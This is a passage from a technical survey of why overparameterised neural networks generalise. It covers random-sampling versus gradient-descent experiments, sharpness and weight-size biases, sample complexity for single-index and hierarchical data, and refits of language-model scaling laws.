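Skalse's own explanation is that the map from a network's weights to functions strongly favours simple functions, and that gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling would. If both hold, the number of weights matters little. Suppose random weights produce the target function with probability p. A learner that keeps drawing random weights until a network fits all the data needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so in effect it chooses from a list of 1/p classifiers. By the union bound, its error is at most about ln(1/p)/n, where n is the number of training examples. Even if p were only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this bound would be about 0.5% with 50,000 examples.

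Most of the evidence for the second claim comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2020). They used tasks with two classes and treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of test inputs. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one once it fitted all the training data, and counted how often each function appeared. They compared these frequencies with each function's probability when parameters are sampled at random, given a perfect fit to the training data.

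The probability that training found a given function closely matched that function's probability under random sampling of parameters. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. Among functions that fit the training data, the probability under random sampling varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions had low test error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the map from parameters to functions is the main source of generalisation, and that the choice of optimiser and batch size has a smaller effect.

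However, they calculated the probabilities from Gaussian processes, which describe random networks of infinite width, because sampling the weights of finite networks would almost never have produced one that fitted the data. For one of the two loss functions, they needed a further approximation. The agreement might not hold for narrower networks.

Chiang and colleagues sampled finite networks by drawing random weights until a network classified every training image correctly. They reported that such networks generalised about as well as trained ones with a similar normalised loss. Their explanation, which Wilson also favours, is that good solutions take up far more volume in weight space than bad ones. They called this the *volume hypothesis*.

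Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced the similarity to poor training. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which is unusually large. A network with such weights makes very confident predictions, so its loss and gradients become tiny as soon as it fits the data, and training practically stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for random sampling. With a standard scale for the initial weights, it reached 96.3%. The scale made no difference to random sampling, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks doesn't change which class they predict.

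Random sampling therefore produced more than four times as many errors as training. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the data, which raised the networks' average accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. So at this sample size, the functions that training finds make up only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

Peleg and Hein's main networks for digits had between 269 and 43,746 weights. Wider networks generalised better after gradient descent, but width made little difference to randomly sampled ones. Greater depth usually made randomly sampled networks generalise worse, and it either hurt those trained by gradient descent or made no difference. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the training algorithm and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their main experiments used at most 32 images, because random sampling soon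 takes too much computation. A classifier that guessed its labels would fit 32 images only once in four billion attempts. For the digits 0 and 7, an easy pair, they also report consistent results with 128 images.

### What happens with more examples

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples and ten classes by using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Their method, which comes from physics and took 645 hours for one network, estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It flips a few weights at a time and lowers the probability of moving to combinations it has already visited many times, until it visits all combinations in the chosen range about equally. The number of settings in each combination is estimated from how much its probability had to be lowered.

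The table gives their results for a network with 75,958 weights. The figures for random sampling are the most common test accuracies among weight settings that fit all the training data. Gradient descent used the whole training set at every step.

| Data | Examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
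| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Most settings that fit 600 digits have a test accuracy near 75%, far above the 10% from guessing, although no training algorithm selected them. This supports part of the volume hypothesis. Gradient descent did better in every case, but its lead shrank from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Pakman and colleagues think this shrinking lead reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues. That study used larger training sets and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised about as well as trained ones, or better.

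The reconciliation is plausible but incomplete. Percentage-point gaps tend to shrink as both methods become more accurate. On digits, the ratio of random sampling's errors to gradient descent's rose from 1.7 with 30 examples to 2.2 with 600. On clothing, it fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It is therefore unclear whether the two methods would converge at 50,000 examples, and networks with ordinary weights may behave differently.

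The effect of network size is also unsettled. Wider randomly drawn networks generalised better in the experiments of Pakman and colleagues, but not in most of Peleg and Hein's. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model that multiplies several matrices together, with or without a nonlinear function between them. It proves that random sampling generalises worse as width increases, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, and better as depth increases. So even in a simple model, the need for gradient descent depends on the network's width and depth.

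Pakman and colleagues caution that whether a function generalises well depends on the target as well as the network, so the hypothesis that good functions have a large volume partly restates what needs explaining. They prefer to treat the large volume as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions, and researchers can measure this bias without choosing a target.

### Small weights against flat minima

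Training may itself favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. In linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. Theorists have proved similar results for some simple networks, but mostly for very small learning rates.

A large learning rate also limits how sharply curved a minimum gradient descent can settle in. In a direction with curvature h, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, the distance grows with every step. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the training loss, is at most 2/η. In practice, the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches this limit and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability.

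Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, show that the preferences for low sharpness and for small weights conflict. Their standard network had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 images, either of digits or from CIFAR-10. They also tested other designs, including a transformer, and the full data sets. Below a critical learning rate, changing the rate hardly affected the final sharpness or the size of the weights. Above it, a higher rate led to lower sharpness but larger weights.

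They explain the conflict with a model that multiplies each input by the square of a weight. Suppose there are two inputs and the true function is x₁ + x₂. The only training example has inputs (1, 3) and label 4, so any squared weights c₁ and c₂ with c₁ + 3c₂ = 4 fit it exactly. Their sum is c₁ + c₂, and with half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness is 4(c₁ + 9c₂).

| Exact fit (c₁, c₂) | Sum of squared weights | Sharpness | Highest stable learning rate | Excess loss |
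|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.33), smallest weights | 1.33 | 48 | 0.042 | 0.56 |
| (1, 1), the true function | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | 0 |
| (4, 0), lowest sharpness | 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 5 |

The last column assumes new inputs are independent standard normal variables. If gradient descent ends at the fit with the smallest weights that its learning rate permits, a rate of 0.05 leads to the true function. A lower rate leads to a fit with smaller weights, and a higher rate leads to one with lower sharpness, but both predict less accurately. Matveev and colleagues show that in this kind of model, neither extreme necessarily gives the lowest expected error.

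Real networks followed this pattern only in part. The smallest weights never gave the lowest test error. On digits with squared error, test error was clearly lowest at an intermediate learning rate. This effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 with log loss and absent there with squared error. Each training step used the whole training set, so the experiments leave out the randomness of ordinary training. They still rule out small weights as the whole explanation. LMU Munich's *Paper Deep Dive* (2026), a summary from the group behind the study, also rejects low sharpness as a sufficient explanation.

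### When stability allows memorisation

Whether low sharpness helps also depends on the inputs. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They define a hidden unit's size as its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. When the training loss is small, stability limits a weighted sum of these sizes to about 1/η, where η is the learning rate. In that sum, each unit's size is multiplied by a factor that includes the square of the share of training inputs that activate the unit. This square is 0.25 for a unit that responds to half the inputs and 0.000001 for one that responds to a single input in 1,000. Stability therefore restrains units that respond to many inputs but hardly affects those that respond to very few.

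The geometry of the data determines whether such specialised units are possible. On the surface of a sphere, a plane can cut off a small cap around any point, so a network can devote one unit to each example. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most n hidden units can fit any labels on n distinct points of a unit sphere with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D is the largest label. With 1,000 examples and labels no larger than 1, that solution is stable at any learning rate up to about 1.99, so low sharpness does not prevent memorisation in this case.

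If the inputs instead lie on a few flat pieces with m dimensions each, isolating single examples is harder. Liang and colleagues prove that the generalisation gap of every stable solution then falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on m, not on the number of input coordinates, although the constants may depend on both. The bound falls slowly even for data on lines (m = 1), where halving it takes 64 times as many examples.

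They tested the contrast on networks with 1,000 hidden units and 50 inputs, adding noise of variance 1 to the labels. After training, they measured the squared difference between each network's output and the noise-free function at the training inputs. It was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere, which means the network had fitted nearly all the noise, and 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines. Most units in the network trained on the sphere responded to less than 10% of the data, while many in the network trained on the lines responded to 10% to 40%. The architecture and training method were the same, so the data determined whether the network memorised the labels or learned a shared pattern.

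Real images lie between these cases. When a network was trained on 30,000 examples labelled by the same function, it soon fitted the noise if the inputs were random, but took tens of thousands of steps to start fitting it if they were handwritten digits. This fits the earlier observation that networks memorise noise images sooner than photographs with random labels. The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, so they can't explain why deep networks do well on photographs.

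### Deriving the bias from training and data

Very different networks often learn similar functions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that convolutional networks and transformers classify images about equally well when they have the same computing budget, data and training recipe. Image generators of different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. These networks have different parameter–function maps, so either the maps share the properties that matter, or their details matter less than Skalse's argument suggests.

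No learning method can generalise on arbitrary data, so a shared bias helps only if it matches regularities in the data. Simon and colleagues point to patterns common to many kinds of images, sounds and text, such as parts that combine into larger wholes. They also cite recent work showing that gradient descent on the full data set closely follows the path it would take with tiny steps and an added penalty on curvature. How that penalty changes the function a network learns is an open problem.

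Some researchers accept that networks have a bias towards simple functions, but regard this as a description that still needs a derivation. They see singular learning theory as a different set of tools for the same goal. They think the explanation depends on how training changes the weights and on particular properties of natural data, so it won't be found in a general statement about large models.

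## How the structure of data sets the number of examples needed

A bias towards simple functions reduces the error only if the right answers are simple in the same sense. The number of examples a network needs therefore depends on the task, and a theory of generalisation has to include some description of the data. That description enters singular learning theory through λ and the kernel formulas through the target's coefficients, but researchers have to supply these values. A different approach starts from a rule that generates the data and derives the number of examples needed.

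### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of some of them. For any unseen input, half of the labellings that agree with the training data give it the label 1 and half give it 0, so any prediction is wrong for half of them. Averaged over these labellings, every learner therefore has an error of 50% on unseen inputs, whatever its architecture or training. This is a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorem.

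For example, if each of the eight three-bit strings has a label of 0 or 1 and a learner is given six of the labels, there are four ways to label the other two strings. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one.

A learner that beats guessing on some labellings must do worse than guessing on others. A formula containing only the architecture, the training method and the sample size gives the same error for every labelling, so it cannot correctly predict a low error on unseen inputs. The classical d/2n avoids this problem by assuming that the model contains the true distribution. That assumption excludes most labellings if the model has few parameters, but almost none if the model is a network that can fit any labels.

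### Smooth functions of many inputs

Perhaps the mildest assumption to add is that similar inputs have similar labels. Suppose the inputs are points in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the target's values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them. Cutting each side in half divides the cube into 2^D cells. Within each cell, the target can be zero at the boundary and either 1/4 or −1/4 at the centre, regardless of its values in other cells. An example in one cell therefore gives no information about the others, so learning the target requires an example in nearly every cell, or about 10¹⁵ examples when D = 50.

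This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) applies it to ImageNet, whose images have an effective dimension of about 50. Learning a generic continuous target would take on the order of e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, examples, but ImageNet has about 10⁷. A smoother target needs fewer examples, because the number required depends on the dimension divided by the number of bounded derivatives, but in 50 dimensions the target would need implausibly many bounded derivatives. Standard kernel methods can also exploit smoothness, so it would not explain why deep networks do better. Real tasks must therefore have some structure beyond smoothness.

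### One hidden direction among a thousand

Data can be structured so that most of the input is irrelevant to the label. In a *single-index model*, the label is y = g(z), where z = u·x, x is a vector of D independent standard normal numbers, and u is an unknown unit vector. Let g(z) = z³ − 3z and D = 1,000. If the learner knew u, it would need only one input, z, instead of 1,000.

A kernel method has fixed features, and the usual kernels treat all directions alike. The target is a cubic polynomial in D = 1,000 inputs. There are D(D + 1)(D + 2)/6, or about 167 million, independent polynomials of that kind, and the kernel gives no extra weight to the right one. Since a kernel fit to n examples has at most n effective degrees of freedom, a million examples recover at most about 0.6% of the target.

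Gradient descent can do better because it can turn a hidden unit's weights towards the hidden direction u. Let w be those weights, scaled to length 1, and let r = w·u be their overlap with u. At a random start, r is about 1/√D, or 0.03. The function z³ − 3z is the third Hermite polynomial, which is uncorrelated with Hermite polynomials of every other degree. The unit's output therefore correlates with the label only through its own third-degree Hermite component, and this correlation is proportional to r³. Gradient descent follows the slope of this correlation, which is proportional to r², and r² starts at only about 0.001.

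Each training step with learning rate η adds about ηr² to the overlap r. It also adds noise of length about η√D in a random direction, and rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks r by a fraction of about η²D. For r to grow, η must be below about r/D, which is D^(−3/2) when r is about D^(−1/2). At that learning rate, r takes about 1/(ηr) steps to double, which is about D². If every step uses a new example, the network needs about D² examples.

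The *information exponent* p of a target is the lowest degree above 0 in its expansion into Hermite polynomials. The target z³ has p = 1, not 3, because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z and the second part is linear. In general, one-pass training needs about D^(p−1) examples, or about D when p = 1. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) shows that ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs about this many steps, not just the simplified version that keeps w at a fixed length.

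*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) reports that gradient descent on a smoothed version of the loss needs only about D^(p/2) examples. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) notes that an algorithm designed for such targets needs only about D examples, up to logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of examples | For D = 1,000 and z³ − 3z |
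|---|---|---|
| Kernel that treats all directions alike | D³/6 | 167 million |
| One-pass gradient descent | D² | 1 million |
| One-pass gradient descent, smoothed loss | D^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Best possible | D | 1,000 |

The last three rows leave out constants and logarithms. The target is the same throughout, and the parameter count of the network appears nowhere.

### Why seeing an example twice helps

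A simple calculation can find the direction from so few examples. For this target, the label is above 2 only when u·x is above 2, and below −2 only when u·x is below −2. Adding up the inputs with labels above 2 and subtracting those with labels below −2 therefore gives an estimate of u. With 10,000 examples, about 455 enter the sum, and the estimate has an overlap of about 0.85 with the true direction.

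One-pass gradient descent on the squared error can't use this information, because the label enters its gradient only as a multiplier. The average of y times x is zero for this target, since the examples with moderate labels exactly cancel those with extreme ones. Any method that uses labels only as multipliers needs about D^(p/2) examples.

Using an example twice removes the restriction. The first step changes w by an amount proportional to ηyx, so the unit's response to the same input on the second step depends on y, and the second gradient contains powers of y. For the cubic target, y has no correlation with z, but the average of y³z is 324, so y³ has a linear part and an information exponent of 1. The *generative exponent* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve, and for polynomial targets it is always 1 or 2.

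*Repetita Iuvant* (2024) proves that repeating examples can overcome the one-pass limit. The 2024 paper on low-dimensional polynomials found the same separation between repeated and one-pass training in a two-layer ReLU network trained on a target with p = 3. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends the approach to targets with several hidden directions.

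Repetition does not always help in this way. If the steps are tiny, the first step hardly changes the response on the second, and the powers of y disappear. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) points out that the best guarantees for full-batch training with infinitely small steps still depend on the information exponent, which suggests the learning rate matters too. Repetition can also help without lowering the exponent. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies a target with a generative exponent of 2, for which transforming the labels does not remove a factor of log D from the number of examples.

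These results show that learning features can reduce the amount of data needed by a factor of a hundred thousand or more. They don't explain why networks need to be deep, because one hidden layer is enough to find a direction.

### Labels from nested rules

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues designed the *random hierarchy model* to study depth. Like a grammar, it expands each class label into a short string of high-level symbols, each of those into a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. For example, a portrait might expand into a face and a background, and the face into eyes and a mouth. Every string has s symbols, and every symbol has m alternative expansions, called synonyms. No string belongs to two different symbols, so the input always determines the label. The rules are chosen at random once and then kept fixed.

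With eight classes, eight symbols per level, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, an input is a string of eight symbols, and all 8⁸ (16.8 million) such strings are valid. None of the earlier assumptions holds here. The data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface, because every string is a valid input. The label depends on all eight symbols, and the target is not smooth, because changing one symbol can change the label.

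A learner could solve the task from the bottom up. If it knew which pairs of input symbols were synonymous with each other, it could replace each pair with one higher-level symbol, halving the length of the input, and then repeat. Synonymous pairs are interchangeable, so they occur equally often as one another in each class, while pairs with different meanings usually do not. To identify synonyms this way, the learner needs enough examples to detect that difference.

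Let n_c be the number of classes and v the number of symbols per level. At a given position, m × v different strings can occur. Starting from one class, there are m^L sequences of choices that lead to a string at that position, so each string results from m^L/(mv) of them on average. Because the rules are random, this number varies from string to string by a relative amount of about

1/√(m^L/(mv)).

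This is the signal. In a training set of n examples, about n/(n_c m v) have a given class and a given string at that position, so the observed frequency has a relative sampling error of about

1/√(n/(n_c m v)).

The signal becomes visible when the two are equal, which gives

n = n_c m^L.

In the example, 512 sequences of choices lead to 64 strings, or eight per string, so the signal is about 35%. The formula gives n = 4,096. At that sample size, each combination of class and string occurs about eight times, so the sampling error is also about 35%. The network needs about one in 4,000 of the possible inputs. Each input has s^L symbols, so m^L grows only as a power of the input length, whereas the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with it.

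### Tests of the hierarchy formula

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and recorded how many examples each needed to bring its test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. This number followed n_c m^L closely for different numbers of classes, synonyms and levels, and did not depend on v. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. The networks were wide enough to fit all the training data, and making them wider did not improve their accuracy, so the parameter count again had no effect.

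To check the mechanism, they replaced pairs of input symbols with synonyms and measured how much the activity inside the networks changed. From the second layer on, the networks became insensitive to these swaps at about the sample size where their test error fell.

Networks with one hidden layer needed to train on a fixed fraction of all possible inputs. So did deep networks in the kernel regime, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy. Learning from a smaller fraction therefore required both depth and feature learning.

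Even with hierarchical data, deep networks did little better than guessing when the rules made every string equally common in all classes, despite training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. In this case, no single part of the input gave any information about the label. Parity is a special case of this. Deep networks can exploit a hierarchy if its lowest level gives statistical clues to the label.

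The formula rests on these experiments and on a heuristic argument. Cagnetta and colleagues proved only that a small network can learn the lowest level in one training step. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) still describes it as a conjecture that deep networks need m^L examples and shallow ones need m raised to the power s^L. The number n_c m^L is also not the smallest possible, since adding a clustering step could reduce it by a factor of √n_c.

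For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. This gives an estimate of about 1,000 to 30,000 training images, comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms for photographs, and other plausible values would change the estimate by orders of magnitude, so it illustrates the model without testing it.

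### Measured curves for language models

For text, researchers have measured how the loss depends on the number of parameters d and the number of training tokens n. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/d^α + B/n^β,

which became known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

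Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the formula's coefficients did not fit them. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The reported confidence interval for one exponent was also so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise independently and found an interval more than forty times as wide as the original. The corrected law is

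loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/d^0.3478 + 2085.43/n^0.3658.

The table compares the last term, which depends on the data, with the classical d/2n for a model with 70 billion parameters. All values are in nats per token.

| Training tokens | d/2n | Data term, 2022 fit as published | Data term, 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 140 billion | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.075 |
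| 2.8 trillion | 0.0125 | 0.13 | 0.058 |

The classical rule predicts a much larger loss than the corrected fit when there is little data, as it did for image classifiers, but a smaller loss above about 250 billion tokens. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is three to six times the classical d/2n, depending on the fit. Doubling the data halves d/2n but cuts the data term by only 18% in the original fit and 22% in the corrected one.

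However, the two columns do not measure quite the same thing. The classical rule gives the loss from estimating the parameters of a regular model that has reached the minimum of its training loss. A language model is usually trained on its text once, so fewer tokens also mean fewer training steps, and the data term includes the loss from stopping before that minimum. The tokens are also not independent. Finally, the data term is inferred by fitting a chosen formula to the total loss and taking the part that depends on n.

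### How much the fits depend on the formula

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that the choice of formula matters. In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of extra data is the same for small and large models. They estimated this benefit directly from a large set of training runs by another group and found that it grows with model size. They therefore propose

loss = E + (A/d^α + B/n^β)^k,

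which is the Chinchilla law if k = 1. Their fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45 on that set and on a second set that they trained themselves, although k was closer to 1 for code and for the original Chinchilla measurements. On their own set of runs, the new formula reduced the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Changing the formula also lowered the estimated floor E on those runs from 1.75 to 1.14. Videau and colleagues explain that no run was large enough for the loss to level off, so the results determine the total loss but not how much of it is constant and how much belongs to a slowly falling term. The size of the data term is therefore uncertain too. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, their rounded coefficients imply that unlimited data would lower the loss by about 0.12 nats under the Chinchilla formula and about 0.2 under theirs. Both figures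 extrapolate far beyond the models they trained.

Even with one formula, different coefficients can fit almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for all fits whose error was within 1% of the minimum on an artificial data set. For some of these fits, estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the scale of the data differed by a factor of 75. On four real data sets, estimates from fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because that procedure had not found the best fit.

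Estimates of the data exponent differ, but all are far below the classical value of 1. For very large models, the exponent in the formula of Videau and colleagues is β × k, which is between 0.15 and 0.20 in their fits, and the Chinchilla fits give 0.24 to 0.37.

### Deriving the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that such small exponents arise because more training text mainly lets a model use words further back.

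Let H(k) be the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees only the previous k tokens. Longer contexts help, but less and less, and the theory assumes that H(k) approaches its limit like k^(−g). The correlation between two tokens also weakens with the distance k between them, like k^(−b). Correlations estimated from n tokens have a sampling error of about 1/√n, so a model can detect them only up to the distance at which k^(−b) equals n^(−1/2). That distance is

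k* = n^(1/(2b)).

If the model quickly learns everything within this distance, its excess loss is about the loss from ignoring everything beyond it. This is proportional to k* to the power −g, or

n^(−g/(2b)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values are g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should then extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and reduce the excess loss by 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The losses of transformers trained from scratch fell at rates consistent with both predictions. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on n, and the curves for different lengths roughly coincided when rescaled by the measured exponents.

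The derivation assumes that the model is large enough, so it contains no parameter count. As in the argument for the random hierarchy model, learning begins when a correlation exceeds the sampling noise.

The prediction isn't entirely independent of the networks it describes. Counting words cannot give H(k) for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of trained networks, though several architectures gave nearly the same value. The comparison also treats the floor H(∞) as negligible, whereas the Chinchilla fits subtract a large floor, which leads to larger exponents. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than in current models trained on trillions of tokens.

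Whether learning within the usable context is fast, as assumed, depends on the architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for kernels and shallow networks. They also note that convolutional networks can beat the predicted rate on some artificial hierarchical data, so the exponent may not be a fundamental limit. Power-law learning curves do not always require a power law in the data either. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found such curves for random walks on graphs with no power law in their structure.

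### Large models on a small corpus

Most language models are trained on far more tokens than they have parameters. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied the opposite case by training models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, repeated many times. Under the classical rule, the largest model should have an excess loss of 3.5 nats per token, and a model with 300 million parameters should have 0.75.

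With the usual training settings, larger models did eventually become worse. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, and too many passes through the text also raised the loss. The picture changed when the researchers tuned the weight decay for each model. The best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. The loss then fell steadily with size, following

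3.43 + 0.05/d^1.02,

with d in billions. The loss of the largest model was about 3.47 nats in total. The fits put the floor at about 1.9, so its excess loss was about 1.6 nats, less than half the classical estimate. More importantly, it went down as d increased, where the classical rule has it going up. Linear regression behaves in the same way, since the best penalty removes the peak near d = n.

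Training several models separately and averaging their outputs helped even more. Three 300-million-parameter models together did better than the estimated loss limit of 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size gave a loss of 3.17, which the usual settings would need about five times as much text to reach. Without extrapolation, five 1.4-billion-parameter models together did as well as the usual settings would with 3.75 times as much text.

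The benefit did not require a large final model. Kim and colleagues generated new text with eight models of 300 million parameters each, then trained one model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way. Both models had the same number of parameters and ultimately learned from the same human text, so neither d nor n can account for the difference.

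In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that strong weight decay is important when training on 100 to 400 million tokens. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters reached a loss of 3.35 on 100 million tokens, although d/2n, the number of parameters divided by twice the number of tokens, is 7 nats. The loss fell to 3.32 when they also trained the model to predict the next token with some earlier tokens hidden. With 200 to 400 million tokens, this additional training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

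Xu and colleagues also found that the penalty for having less text grew with model size, which the Chinchilla formula does not allow. Their formula, which links d and n, predicted the losses at 400 million tokens from those at smaller dataset sizes with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. For unlimited model size, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a data exponent of 0.125 and a floor of 0.31 nats. Kim and colleagues, using text from the same web collection, obtained exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96. Because the estimated floors differ by about 1.6 nats per token, we cannot tell from these experiments how much of the remaining loss more text could remove.
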